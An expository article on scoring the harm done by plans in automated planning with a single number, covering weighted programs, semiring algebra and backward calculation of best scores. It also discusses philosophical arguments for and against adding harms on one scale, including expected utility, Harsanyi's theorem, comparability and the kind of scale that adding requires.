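# Scoring harm with a single number: common measures, choice of weights and the ranking of plans

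## How a plan gets a damage score

Automated planning is the branch of computer science concerned with finding sequences of actions, or plans, that lead from a given situation to a desired one. Planners usually compare plans by length, time or money. They can also compare them by the harm done along the way, and the simplest way to record that harm is as a single number. Someone assigns a weight to each kind of harm, and the planner adds up the weights of the harms each plan causes and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

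The procedure is simple, but it relies on assumptions that have long been disputed. It puts a broken bone and a breach of confidence on one scale, which implies that enough breaches are as bad as the broken bone. Many moral philosophers accept this. Others hold that some harms take priority over any number of lesser ones, or deny that such different harms have a common measure at all. Measurement theorists add their own conditions, which concern what must be true of things before numbers can represent them. Most of these objections each concern one operation in the procedure, so they are easier to follow once the operations have been described.

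### Plans, programs and traces

Majer and Sedlár made the procedure precise in a short 2023 abstract, *Weighted Programs and Ethical Planning*. They start from textbook planning theory, in which an action takes the world from one state to another, or to any of several if its outcome is uncertain. A plan is a sequence of actions. A planning problem consists of a starting state and a set of goal states, and a plan solves the problem if it is certain to end in a goal state. Majer and Sedlár also ask how much damage the plan does and whether another plan reaches the goal with less.

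A single program can describe all the plans at once. It is built from basic actions, whose inner workings it leaves out, and it can combine them in four ways: do P and then Q; if B holds do P, otherwise do Q; repeat P while B holds; and P ⊕ Q, which means "do P or Q" without specifying which. A program with several such open choices has many possible runs. For example, the runs of "while the goal does not hold, do p or q" include every sequence of p's and q's that stops on reaching the goal.

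Another kind of instruction, a weighting, adds a value to the record of the current run. Programs with open choices and weightings are called weighted programs. Batz, Gallus and colleagues (2022) advocated them in *A Programming Paradigm for Specifying Mathematical Models* as a general way to write down mathematical problems. In their main example, a person on a skiing trip of n days can, each morning, rent skis for 1 euro or buy them for y euros and ski free from then on. The problem is to find the least the trip can cost. The program is a loop that subtracts one from n and then either adds 1 to the bill, or adds y and sets n to zero. One can calculate the answer from the program's text without running it. The ethical planner has the same structure, with damage in place of euros.

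Each run produces a trace of its actions and weights in the order they occurred. The sequence of actions is the plan, and the weights combine into that plan's damage score.

### Testing for damage after every step

The weights get into the trace through a conditional instruction:

if B then E else F

This adds the weight E to the record if the statement B is true at that moment, and the weight F if it is false. Usually F is "no weight", so a harm that does not occur adds nothing. A designer could choose another F to penalize a plan when something good is not happening, such as when a patient is still untreated. Majer and Sedlár do not pursue this.

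They call a statement "ethically sensitive" if its truth amounts to some form of damage; "damage statement" is a handier name. Given damage statements B₁ to Bₙ with weights E₁ to Eₙ, they string the instructions together into one test:

ET := if B₁ then E₁ else F₁; … ; if Bₙ then Eₙ else Fₙ

They then insert ET after every instruction of the program that generates the plans. This test runs immediately after each action and adds the weight of every damage statement that is true at that point.

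Take three plans that reach the same goal. P1 causes one fracture. P2 causes six bruises, to six different people. P3 discloses three confidential records. Let the weights be 10 for a fracture, 1 for a bruise and 3 for a disclosure, so that the test reads:

if *fracture* then 10 else 0; if *bruise* then 1 else 0; if *disclosure* then 3 else 0

Suppose also that each harm happens in a separate step, and that the statement describing it is true only in that step. Then the test adds 10 once in P1, adds 1 six times in P2, and adds 3 three times in P3.

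| Plan | Harms | Weights in the trace | Damage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | one fracture | 10 | 10 |
| P2 | six bruises, to six people | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 |
| P3 | three disclosures of records | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |

P2 has the lowest total and wins.

This result depends on both suppositions. If the first damage statement were "someone has a broken bone", it would stay true until the bone healed, and the test would count the same fracture again after every later step. The other supposition matters because a statement can only be true or false. If one action bruised all six people at once, the single statement "someone has just suffered a bruise" would add 1 to the score, not 6. The score would reflect the number of people bruised only if the designer had written a separate statement for each person.

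### The algebra of the weights

Majer and Sedlár require only that the weights form a semiring, which is a set of values with two operations and two special elements. The operation ⊗ accumulates weights along one plan, and ⊕ combines the scores of alternative plans. Adding along a plan and taking the smallest total among plans is one choice of these operations. The element 𝟙 stands for "no weight" and 𝟘 for "absolute weight". (Majer and Sedlár write · for ⊗ and + for ⊕, as algebraists do, but this can be confusing here because · is ordinary addition in the most familiar case.) A semiring has to obey the following laws.

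| Law | In symbols | What it means for damage |
|---|---|---|
| ⊗ is associative | (a ⊗ b) ⊗ c = a ⊗ (b ⊗ c) | It makes no difference how one groups the steps of a plan |
| 𝟙 is neutral for ⊗ | 𝟙 ⊗ a = a = a ⊗ 𝟙 | A harmless step leaves the score as it was |
| ⊕ is associative and commutative | (a ⊕ b) ⊕ c = a ⊕ (b ⊕ c); a ⊕ b = b ⊕ a | It makes no difference in which order one compares the plans |
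| 𝟘 is neutral for ⊕ | 𝟘 ⊕ a = a | An option with the absolute weight changes nothing in the comparison |
| ⊗ distributes over ⊕ | a ⊗ (b ⊕ c) = (a ⊗ b) ⊕ (a ⊗ c), and the same from the right | One can compare two options first and add a harm that they share afterwards |
| 𝟘 annihilates | 𝟘 ⊗ a = 𝟘 = a ⊗ 𝟘 | Nothing else in a plan can undo an absolute weight |

The three-plan example uses the tropical semiring. Its values are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, together with ∞. Its ⊗ is ordinary addition and its ⊕ takes the minimum, so 𝟙 is the number 0, since adding 0 changes nothing, and 𝟘 is ∞. For example, the distributive law gives 5 + min(2, 3) = min(5 + 2, 5 + 3) = 7. In this notation, the score of P2 is 1 ⊗ 1 ⊗ 1 ⊗ 1 ⊗ 1 ⊗ 1 = 6, and the lowest of the three plans' scores is 10 ⊕ 6 ⊕ 9 = 6.

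The table does not require ⊗ to be commutative. A designer could choose a semiring in which the order of the bruise and the disclosure affects the score, although it does not in the tropical semiring. The tropical semiring also gives no credit for good deeds. Its best value is 0, every other weight makes the score worse, and no later step can bring the score down again. Sedlár (2024), in *Completeness of Finitely Weighted Kleene Algebra With Tests*, calls a partially ordered semiring integral when 𝟙 is its best element, as 0 is here.

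In the same paper, Sedlár reads a ⊗ b as the weight a together with the weight b, 𝟙 as an inert weight, and 𝟘 as the worst weight in semirings where it is the bottom of the order. A designer might reserve 𝟘, here ∞, for killing someone. Any plan with a finite score, however many bruises it involved, would then beat any plan that kills. But because ∞ + 1 and ∞ + ∞ both equal ∞, a plan that kills one person gets the same score as a plan that kills a hundred, and the scores cannot be used to rank the plans when every available plan includes a killing. In *Kleene Algebra With Tests for Weighted Programs* (Sedlár 2023), the value ∞ on a trace means either that the trace carries an absolute weight or that the program cannot produce it. A best score of ∞ is therefore not enough to determine whether the planner found only forbidden plans or no plan at all.

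Sedlár also argues that practical problems usually have a limit above which every path counts as too long, and he models this with a finite version of the tropical semiring in which any sum above the limit becomes ∞. This is harmless for path lengths, but it matters morally when the weights represent harms, because any harm with a nonzero weight reaches the absolute weight if it occurs often enough. With a limit of 100 and a weight of 1 per bruise, a plan that causes 101 bruises gets the same score as a plan that kills someone.

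### Why ⊕ has to be idempotent

To pick out the best plan, ⊕ must be idempotent, meaning that a ⊕ a = a, which the semiring laws do not require. If two plans tie at 6, the best available score is 6. Taking the minimum gives 6, but ordinary addition gives 12, which is the combined score of both plans rather than the score of the best one.

Sometimes a score should count both branches of a program. *Weighted GKAT* (Van Koevering, Różowski and Silva, 2025) models a game in which a player tosses a coin, wins a dollar for each head and has to stop at the first tail. After a head, the program splits into two branches, each with weight 1. One branch pays the dollar and the other continues the game. Here ⊕, the operation that combines branches, is ordinary addition, so both branches count as if both ran, and the total is the correct expected winnings of one dollar. A planner choosing between a fracture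 and six bruises needs a different ⊕, one that counts only the branch it chooses.

An idempotent ⊕ defines a ranking: b is at least as good as a if a ⊕ b = b. In the tropical semiring, this reverses the usual numerical order, so 0 ranks highest and ∞ lowest. Majer and Sedlár also require completeness, so that ⊕ has a value even for infinitely many runs, which a loop can produce. They write that, given both properties, the combined value is the weight of the optimal run.

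That claim needs a qualification, because the result of ⊕ is guaranteed to be the score of an actual plan only if ⊕ always returns one of its two inputs, as the tropical minimum does. Sedlár points out that the order on a semiring need not be linear, so two scores may not be comparable. If each plan has two totals, added up separately, and ⊕ takes the minimum of each, all the laws hold and ⊕ is idempotent. But (1, 4) ⊕ (3, 2) is (1, 2), which is better than both scores and belongs to neither plan. A designer who wants to keep several kinds of harm separate therefore cannot assume that ⊕ will return the score of an actual plan.

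A second problem concerns uncertainty. The operation ⊕ ranges over all the traces of a program, and a program can have several traces because the planner has a choice or because an action can have more than one outcome. Suppose that an action might bruise a bystander and that the plan reaches its goal either way. Read literally, the definitions make ⊕ keep the trace without the bruise, so the plan gets the score of its least harmful run. Computer scientists call this "angelic" nondeterminism, because every open question resolves in one's favour. Majer and Sedlár do not discuss this problem, which would be serious for a planner in actual use. It does not arise in the three-plan example, where every action has one outcome.

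### Finding the best score by working backwards

One can compare three plans by listing their traces. But a program with ten two-way choices in a row has 1,024 plans, and a program with a loop may have infinitely many. Instead of listing every plan, Batz and colleagues calculate from the end of the program to its beginning, generalizing a method that Edsger Dijkstra developed in the 1970s for proving programs correct.

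The calculation starts from a function f that gives each final state a value, to account for anything still to be added to the score after the program ends. For a damage score, f is normally 0 everywhere. The weakest preweighting of a program C, written wp[C](f), gives the best score obtainable from each starting state. It is calculated using one rule for each kind of instruction.

| Instruction | wp[…](f) | In the tropical semiring |
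|---|---|---|
| add weight a | a ⊗ f | a plus the value of what follows |
| C₁; C₂ | wp[C₁](wp[C₂](f)) | work out C₂ first, then C₁ |
| if B then C₁ else C₂ | wp[C₁](f) where B is true, wp[C₂](f) where it is false | follow the branch that applies |
| C₁ ⊕ C₂ | wp[C₁](f) ⊕ wp[C₂](f) | keep the smaller value |
| an action with one outcome | f in the state to which the action leads | no change in the total |

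(In Batz and colleagues' language the only basic actions are assignments of values to variables, and the last row carries their rule over to actions in general.)

For the three plans, let p be an action that breaks someone's bone, q₁ to q₆ actions that each bruise one person, and r₁ to r₃ actions that each disclose a record. The program is:

(p; ET) ⊕ (q₁; ET; q₂; ET; … ; q₆; ET) ⊕ (r₁; ET; r₂; ET; r₃; ET)

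The calculation works backwards from the end of the third branch, where f is 0. The last instruction there is the test after r₃. In the state that r₃ leads to, *disclosure* is true and the other two damage statements are false, so the test adds 3 + 0 + 0 and the value just before it is 3. The action r₃ itself adds nothing. The test after r₂ adds 3 for another disclosure, which brings the value to 6, and the test after r₁ brings it to 9. In the second branch, the same method raises the value from 0 to 6 in steps of 1. The first branch has a single test and a value of 10. Applying the rule for open choices to the two that remain gives 10 ⊕ 6 ⊕ 9 = 6.

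This is the score of the best plan, not the plan itself. Recording which branch gave the smaller value at each choice recovers the plan. Here it was the second branch.

Batz and colleagues prove that the backward calculation always agrees with the list. For any program C and starting state, wp[C](f) equals the ⊕-combination, over all terminating runs, of the run's weight ⊗ the value of f in its final state. The backward calculation saves work because plans share parts. With ten two-way choices in a row, it handles each choice once for every state the program might then be in, however many plans pass through that state. The distributive law permits this, but whether harms obey that law is both an ethical and a mathematical question.

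Doing nothing generally does no damage, so if a program allowed runs that stop short of the goal, "do nothing" would score 0 and rank first. Majer and Sedlár prevent this by defining a program as solving a planning problem only if every state in which it can end is a goal state. The function f can also be used to get the same effect. Setting it to 0 in goal states and ∞ in all others excludes any run that misses the goal from the comparison.

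Loops take a little more work because they may run any number of times. The method starts with the value 𝟘 (that is, ∞) in every state, applies the rule for one pass of the loop, puts the result back in, and repeats. The first round gives the right value only where the loop stops at once, the second where at most one pass is enough, and so on. For the skiing trip with skis at 3 euros, the rounds go as follows.

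| Days left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Round 1 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Round 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Further rounds change nothing. In general, the answer is the smaller of n and y, which means renting for a short trip and buying for a long one.

This calculation excludes runs that never end, which suits a planner with a goal. Batz and colleagues also define a "liberal" version that includes them. Under that version, a program that could stall forever without hurting anyone would have a best score of 0, and stalling would rank above every plan that gets something done but causes some harm.

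### Checking such programs by machine

A designer may want to make a plan-generating program faster or easier to read and be sure that its scores stay the same. Sedlár's 2023 paper extends Kleene algebra with tests, an established algebra of programs, to prove such equivalences by manipulating equations. He uses it to turn the skiing program into an equivalent one without a loop and gets the same optimum. His 2024 paper shows that for finite sets of weights that meet a few further conditions, the algebra's laws are enough to derive every equation that holds between such programs.

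Whether an algorithm can settle these questions depends on how equivalence is defined. The natural definition requires two programs to give the same total weight to every trace, but over the tropical semiring no algorithm can decide this in general. Van Koevering and colleagues instead use a stricter notion, bisimilarity, which requires the programs to match step by step, weights included. For a language with weighted branching and otherwise deterministic control flow, their procedure decides bisimilarity in time proportional to n³ log² n, where n is the combined size of the two programs. A program that adds 2 and then 1 is not bisimilar to one that adds 1 and then 2, though both runs end at 3. Bisimilar programs therefore always give equal scores, but programs that are not bisimilar may do so too.

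The time bound also assumes a fixed number of tests, which is a significant assumption for damage scoring because each damage statement is a test. Twenty statements can be true or false in about a million combinations, and the procedure works with these combinations one by one.

Verification, meaning a machine-checked proof that the best score lies above or below some bound, is more recent. Ahrens, Rode and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Weighted Programming*, built a prototype on top of Caesar, an existing verifier for probabilistic programs. It translates a weighted program and its claimed bound into logical formulas and passes these to an automatic solver. The process is semi-automatic; loops in particular need special proof rules, such as checking an invariant that holds on every pass. Their case studies concern queueing costs, database records,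 security clearances and a concurrent counter. None concerns harm, but the method transfers directly. In the tropical semiring, a proved lower bound of 6 would mean that every plan the program can generate does at least 6 units of damage, and a proved upper bound of 6 would mean that some plan does at most 6. *Propositional Dynamic Logic with Program Costs* (2026) treats a closely related claim, that a program can reach a given condition at a cost of at most m. For each formula, the paper looks for an upper limit on the weights to consider when checking whether the formula can be true.

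### What the construction leaves open

These methods all take the weights as given. In Majer and Sedlár's test, E₁ to Eₙ are placeholders, and the abstract contains no method for filling them in and no worked ethical case. Majer and Sedlár also say explicitly that their approach imposes no particular algebra and that the tropical semiring is one example among others. Batz and colleagues list eight semirings with their uses, including one in which ⊗ keeps only the tightest limit met along a run instead of adding.

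The verdict for P2 therefore depends on two decisions somebody has made outside the construction. The first is that a fracture is ten times as bad as a bruise and a disclosure three times as bad. The second is that six bruises to six people are together six times as bad as one.

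## The case for adding all harms on one scale

A planner that has to act trades harms against one another whether or not anyone has written down weights. If it chooses P2, which causes six bruises, over P1, which causes one fracture, it treats a fracture as worse than six bruises. If it would also choose one fracture over fourteen bruises, then on an additive scale a fracture weighs between 6 and 14 times as much as a bruise. People who defend a single number usually start from this point and argue that refusing to set weights only hides them in the planner's choices, where nobody can check them.

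Hidden weights are also likely to be inconsistent, which does further damage. Suppose a hospital runs two planning programs. The first treats a fracture as equal to ten bruises, so it will cause nine bruises to prevent one fracture. The second treats a fracture as equal to three bruises, so it will cause one fracture to prevent four bruises. Together, the two programs cause five extra bruises and leave the number of fractures unchanged. Everyone can agree that this is a bad result, however much they think fractures matter. It could not happen if both programs used the same weights, because each trade would have to lower the same total.

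A critic can answer that someone who has to choose between two unranked harms may pick one without judging it the better option. This seems right about a single choice, but it is less convincing about a program that makes the same kind of choice thousands of times. If the program's picks follow a pattern, weights can often describe it, and if they follow none, the program risks losses like the hospital's.

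### What the expected-utility axioms deliver

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about a consistent chooser. This chooser ranks lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. L ≽ M means "L is at least as good as M", L ≻ M means "L is better than M", and pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that leads to L with probability p and otherwise to N. The theorem assumes four axioms.

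| Axiom | Statement | Applied to harms |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L | Of a fracture and three disclosures, one is worse or they are equally bad |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | If bruises are better than disclosures and disclosures better than a fracture, bruises are better than a fracture |
| Continuity | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then for some p strictly between 0 and 1, pL + (1 − p)N is exactly as good as M | Some risk of a fracture is exactly as bad as a certain bruise |
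| Independence | L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0 | Mixing the same chance of a third harm into both options does not change which is better |

A chooser satisfies all four axioms exactly when one can give each outcome a damage number d such that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the lower expected d. The expected d is the average of the damage numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The numbers are unique except for the choice of unit and starting point, which means that d can be replaced by a·d + b, for any positive a and any b, but by nothing else.

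The theorem also suggests a way to find the weights. "No harm" is set at 0 and a fracture at 10. The chooser then identifies the risk of a fracture, with no harm otherwise, that is exactly as bad as a disclosure that is sure to happen. If that risk is 30%, a disclosure gets 0.3 × 10 = 3. If a sure bruise is as bad as a 10% risk of a fracture, a bruise gets 1. These are the weights in the three-plan example, but they now rest on the chooser's comparisons of risks rather than on anyone's feeling for numbers. They also apply to uncertain outcomes. An action with a 50% chance of bruising a bystander has an expected damage of 0.5, whereas Majer and Sedlár's ⊕, read literally, would count no damage.

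Transitivity is the easiest axiom to defend. Someone who prefers P1 to P2, P2 to P3 and P3 to P1 would pay a little for each exchange and end up back where they started, with less money. The usual argument for independence is that an outcome which would be the same under both options gives no reason to choose between them. Continuity looks plausible in everyday life, since people run small risks of serious injury to avoid minor inconveniences. But it rules out an absolute weight. If killing scores ∞, so does any chance of killing, and no risk of death, however small, can be exactly as bad as a bruise, as continuity requires. Philosophers dispute a parallel assumption about numbers of harms, the Archimedean condition. Completeness has perhaps drawn the most criticism, mainly because some pairs of options seem to stay unranked even after one of them improves slightly.

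### From whole outcomes to sums

The theorem assigns one number to each whole outcome, such as "six bruises". The four axioms don't require that number to be six times the number for one bruise. If no harm scores 0 and a fracture scores 10, someone who finds six bruises as bad as a 90% risk of a fracture gives them 9, and can still satisfy every axiom. Adding harms together therefore requires further conditions.

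Describe an outcome by a list of attributes, such as the number of fractures x₁, of bruises x₂ and of disclosures x₃. An additive representation is a formula

D(x₁, x₂, x₃) = d₁(x₁) + d₂(x₂) + d₃(x₃)

that ranks outcomes correctly. The main condition for having one is preferential independence: when two outcomes agree on some attributes, the level at which they agree makes no difference to which outcome is better. This has to hold for every group of attributes. If at least three attributes matter, the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and the attributes vary finely enough to allow exact trade-offs, then an additive formula exists. With only two attributes, a further condition is necessary. Preferential independence can easily fail. Patients who are already on painkillers for a fracture may hardly notice a bruise, so the number of bruises worth accepting to avoid a disclosure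 would depend on the number of fractures, and no sum would fit.

When the chooser also ranks lotteries, a coin toss gives a simpler test. In the first lottery, heads brings a fracture and a disclosure, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the fracture and tails only the disclosure. Both lotteries carry a 50% chance of each harm. A chooser who is indifferent between them, with "no harm" at 0, must have

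½ D(both) + ½ · 0 = ½ D(fracture) + ½ D(disclosure),

so D(both) is the sum of the other two. In general, the expected-utility number is additive over attributes exactly when the chooser is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute, taken separately, the same probabilities.

A sum with positive weights also respects a much weaker principle that is hard to give up. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, call it Strong Pareto: if one option is better than another on some dimension and at least as good on every other, it is better overall. They defend it against recent counterexamples and treat it as the starting point for any systematic account of how separate values combine. No plan can be better in this way than the one with the lowest total, because a plan that caused less of one harm and no more of the rest would have a lower total still. Many rules that do not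 add harms also satisfy Strong Pareto, so the principle gives a reason to accept sums but does not show that they are required.

The argument so far does not establish that six bruises have a weight of 6, because d₂ in the formula above can be any function of the number of bruises, including one that rises steeply or levels off. Making the weight proportional to the number of bruises requires treating what happens to each person as a separate attribute.

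### Harsanyi's theorem and the objection to it

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding all harms on one scale. It assumes that the members of a group, and a planner acting for the group, all rank lotteries in line with the four axioms. It also assumes an ethical condition, that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem then implies that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

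The coin toss shows why. Let Ann and Ben each care only about whether they themselves suffer a bruise. In the first lottery, heads bruises both and tails bruises neither. In the second, heads bruises Ann and tails bruises Ben. Ann faces a 50% chance of a bruise in either case, so she is indifferent, and so is Ben. The planner must be indifferent too, which by the same calculation as before gives

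D(both) = D(Ann) + D(Ben).

If the planner is also impartial and gives each person's bruise the same number, two bruises to two people are twice as bad as one. Adding people one at a time gives six bruises a weight of 6. One of the two judgments behind the verdict for P2 is that six bruises to six people are six times as bad as one. That judgment therefore follows from expected utility, impartiality and a condition about unanimous indifference that seems very weak. This is a very good argument for someone who wants to add harms across people.

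Harsanyi took this theorem, and a companion result about an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, as a foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should maximize the sum of well-being. Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012, first published in 1991) describes the two results as axiomatizations of "weighted utilitarian" rules (his quotation marks). The economist Amartya Sen had already objected to Harsanyi's reading. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote him as finding one theorem "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense" and the other "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse this verdict without examining it much further, while those who worked along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it.

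Sen argued, and Weymark formalized the point, that the numbers in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem represent a ranking of lotteries, and that the axioms do not imply that these numbers measure well-being. Suppose a woman thinks a fracture would be five times as bad for her as a bruise, but dislikes gambling with her health. She might find a bruise for sure as bad as a one-in-ten risk of a fracture. Her choices under risk then give a fracture ten times the weight of a bruise. If everybody is like her, Harsanyi's sum is 10 for P1, which causes one fracture, and 6 for P2, which causes six bruises. A planner who follows his theorem would therefore choose P2. But the losses of well-being add up to 5 for P1 and 6 for P2, so a utilitarian should choose P1.

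In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that this objection assumes "well-being" already names a precise quantity, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may or may not measure. She denies that the word has such a precise, independent meaning. On her view, there may be no fact that the fracture is "really" five times as bad apart from some way of measuring it, and choices under risk are one such way. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that John Broome and Mathias Risse rightly pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think their proposal rescues Harsanyi's interpretation.

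The designer of a planner can avoid part of this dispute. Anyone who accepts the axioms and the condition on unanimous indifference should add up harms to different people, whether or not the result counts as utilitarianism. But the weights then have to come from choices under risk. People might say in a questionnaire that a fracture is 5 times worse than a bruise, while their choices under risk imply a weight of 10.

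Part of Harsanyi's approach also works without a single number. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) respond to the common complaint that welfare consists of different goods that are hard to compare. They develop a version of his approach that does not depend on the expected-utility axioms. This helps utilitarians but doesn't help justify a damage score, because without completeness (the requirement that any two options can be ranked), no single number can represent the whole ranking.

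### Is comparability built into the language?

Completeness therefore needs its own defence, and the most ambitious recent one comes from the study of grammar. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that every comparative expression in natural language obeys a principle they call Comparability: for any gradable word F, if two things are both F to some degree, at least one of them is at least as F as the other. A thing is F to some degree if it is at least as F as itself, a condition that excludes the square root of two from comparisons of height. If F is "bad", Comparability would imply that any two harms can be ranked, even if only as equally bad.

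The first argument for a single scale concerns inferences that people make without hesitation, such as "The bruises aren't as bad as the fracture. So the fracture is worse than the bruises." This sounds as safe as any inference could, even with "funny", "healthy" or an invented adjective in place of "bad". But if two harms could be unranked, the premise would be true of them and the conclusion false. The same goes for "The disclosures are no worse than the fracture. So the fracture is at least as bad as the disclosures."

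An opponent might say that these inferences seem valid only because anyone who uses a comparative takes it for granted that the two things are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this objection with "if" clauses, which normally preserve what a speaker takes for granted. For example, "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" still takes it for granted that Ryan has a Ferrari. Suppose that Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's but contains more mistakes. "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" sounds fine, and nobody would object that the speaker had taken it for granted that the papers were comparable.

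The second argument uses a principle called Strong Monotonicity: if x is F and y is not F, then x is more F than y. For example, if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara is healthier than Sam. Philosophers who believe in unranked options often say that some clarinet career is unranked against some law career, and remains so if the clarinetist earns $10 more. If this can happen at one salary, it should be possible at any. Let x be a clarinet career that pays just too little to count as good, and let x⁺ be one that pays $10 more and is good. By assumption, some law career y is unranked against both. But if y is good, it is better than x, and if y is not good, x⁺ is better than y. Either way, y is ranked against one of them, which contradicts the assumption.

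The opponent could make an exception at that point, claiming that no law career there is unranked against both x and x⁺. But the same reasoning applies where careers start to be very good or extremely good, so the exceptions multiply until little room is left for unranked careers. Dorr and colleagues conclude that the supposed examples are borderline cases, which any vague word has.

The main published reply is Carlson and Risberg's *In defense of value incomparability* (2025), which answers the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. The natural way to resist those arguments is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl report that Johan Gustafsson rejects it for "good" because it conflicts with incomparability. Rejecting it means accepting that a good career might fail to be better than one that is not good. That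 sounds odd, but so does the claim that there is always a fact about whether three breaches of confidence are worse than a broken bone, and it isn't clear that usage can settle which to accept. In a companion paper that draws further conclusions from Comparability, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl acknowledge that readers who reject those conclusions may treat them as more evidence against it.

Their own account also leaves room for keeping harms separate. They don't count "more edifying and entertaining" as a genuine comparative, because one book can be more edifying and another more entertaining. "More damaging to health and privacy" looks like the same kind of phrase. Comparability would apply to it only if there were a single property of being damaging overall, and someone who keeps two separate totals may doubt that there is one.

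Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, they have established only an order, not a measure of how much worse one harm is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for the lack of a cardinal scale, one on which sizes and not just positions are meaningful, and treats whether two things can be compared at all as a separate question. A rule that always gives fractures priority over bruises, however many there are of each, fully satisfies Comparability but provides no number of bruises equal to a fracture.

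### The kind of scale that adding requires

Severity grades illustrate the problem. Suppose a panel grades a bruise as mild, a disclosure as moderate and a fracture as severe, and a designer codes these grades as 1, 2 and 3. P1 then scores 3 and P2 and P3 each score 6, so the plan with the fracture has the lowest total. If the designer instead uses 1, 3 and 10, which keep the same order, the plan with six bruises has the lowest total. Both codings are equally correct because the scale is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the grades matters. The panel's judgment therefore cannot determine which plan has the lower total.

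An interval scale is more informative because its differences have meaning. But its zero is a convention, as it is for temperature in degrees Celsius, so an interval scale is still not enough for adding harms. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every total by that number and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, but adding the same amount to every weight can change the ranking. Adding 2 to each weight gives the following result.

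| Plan | Original weights | Weights doubled | Weights plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, one fracture | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| P2, six bruises | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| P3, three disclosures | 9 | 18 | 15 |

Adding 2 to each harm's weight has reversed the ranking. A plan with k harms gains 2k, so the shift penalizes plans with many small harms. Adding weights therefore requires a ratio scale, like those for length and mass, where zero means "none" and only the unit can be chosen freely.

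If the outcome numbers are additive, the expected-utility approach gives weights on a ratio scale, even though von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers are unique only up to a·d + b and so form an interval scale. These numbers belong to whole outcomes, so adding b to all of them raises each plan's score by b, however many harms the plan contains, and leaves the ranking unchanged. The weight of a single harm is the difference between the number for the outcome with that harm and the number for the outcome without it, so b cancels out. It would be a mistake to use numbers from an interval scale with an arbitrary zero directly as weights. The semiring has a corresponding safeguard in the law that 𝟙 is neutral, which means that in the tropical case a step that does no harm has to score 0.

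A designer who has only ordered grades can avoid adding them. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) takes its weights from a finite ordered scale and uses them as thresholds. An agent sets a minimum for each value, and a statement about the world is acceptable only if it reaches the minimum on every value. In the paper's example, the minimums are 1 on one value and 2 on another, so a statement with 2 and 1 fails, while one with 1 and 3 passes. Relabelling the grades doesn't change these verdicts as long as the order stays the same. However, a high grade on one value can never make up for a low grade on another, as it could if the grades were added.

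### Planners that already add

Planning programs have long added up costs. *Answer Set Planning Under Action Costs* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2011) presents a language that lets a user attach a cost to each action and ask for the plan with the lowest total. In one of its examples, a well-known puzzle, four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross a bridge at night have a single lamp, and at most two can cross at once, at the slower one's pace. Letting the fastest person escort each of the others takes 19 minutes. The best plan takes 17 and sends the two slowest across together. Minimizing a total can find good plans that are not obvious, and adding is uncontroversial here because minutes are a ratio scale.

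Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, score broken rules on the same scale as achieved goals. Some systems make it impossible for a program to break a rule. Shams and colleagues argue that an agent may do better to break one if compliance would prevent it from achieving an important goal or following a more important rule. They define a plan's utility as the total value of the goals it achieves minus the total penalty for the rules it breaks, and their planner selects the plans with the highest utility. If a plan triggers the same rule several times, each violation counts separately, so two violations carry twice the penalty of one.

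Their example is a response to an earthquake. Running a hospital adds 25 to a plan's score and organizing a survivors' camp adds 18. Building a shelter too soon after a shock subtracts 5, and failing to stop water distribution after someone detects poison subtracts 10. Suppose one plan achieves both goals but violates both norms, while another only runs the hospital and violates neither. The first scores 25 + 18 − 5 − 10 = 28 and the second scores 25, so the planner chooses the first.

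This scale has to do more than a damage score, because it measures benefits and harms in the same unit. Its results also depend just as much on where zero is set. Adding 10 to all four numbers leaves the first plan's score at 28, since the two goals gain what the two violations lose, but raises the second plan's score to 35, so the second plan wins. The choice between a hospital that breaks no rules and a larger operation that leaves poisoned water in circulation therefore depends on what 25, 18, 5 and 10 measure. The example gives these numbers without basing them on a survey or price.

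## The case for putting some harms before others

The earthquake planner leaves poisoned water in circulation because it gains more points for a survivors' camp than it loses for the violation. Any planner that adds up weighted harms will accept a grave harm to avoid enough lesser ones. If a death has a weight of 1,000,000 and a bruise a weight of 1, the planner will choose a plan that kills one person over a plan that causes 1,000,001 bruises. Giving death a higher weight raises the number of bruises needed, but some number is always enough.

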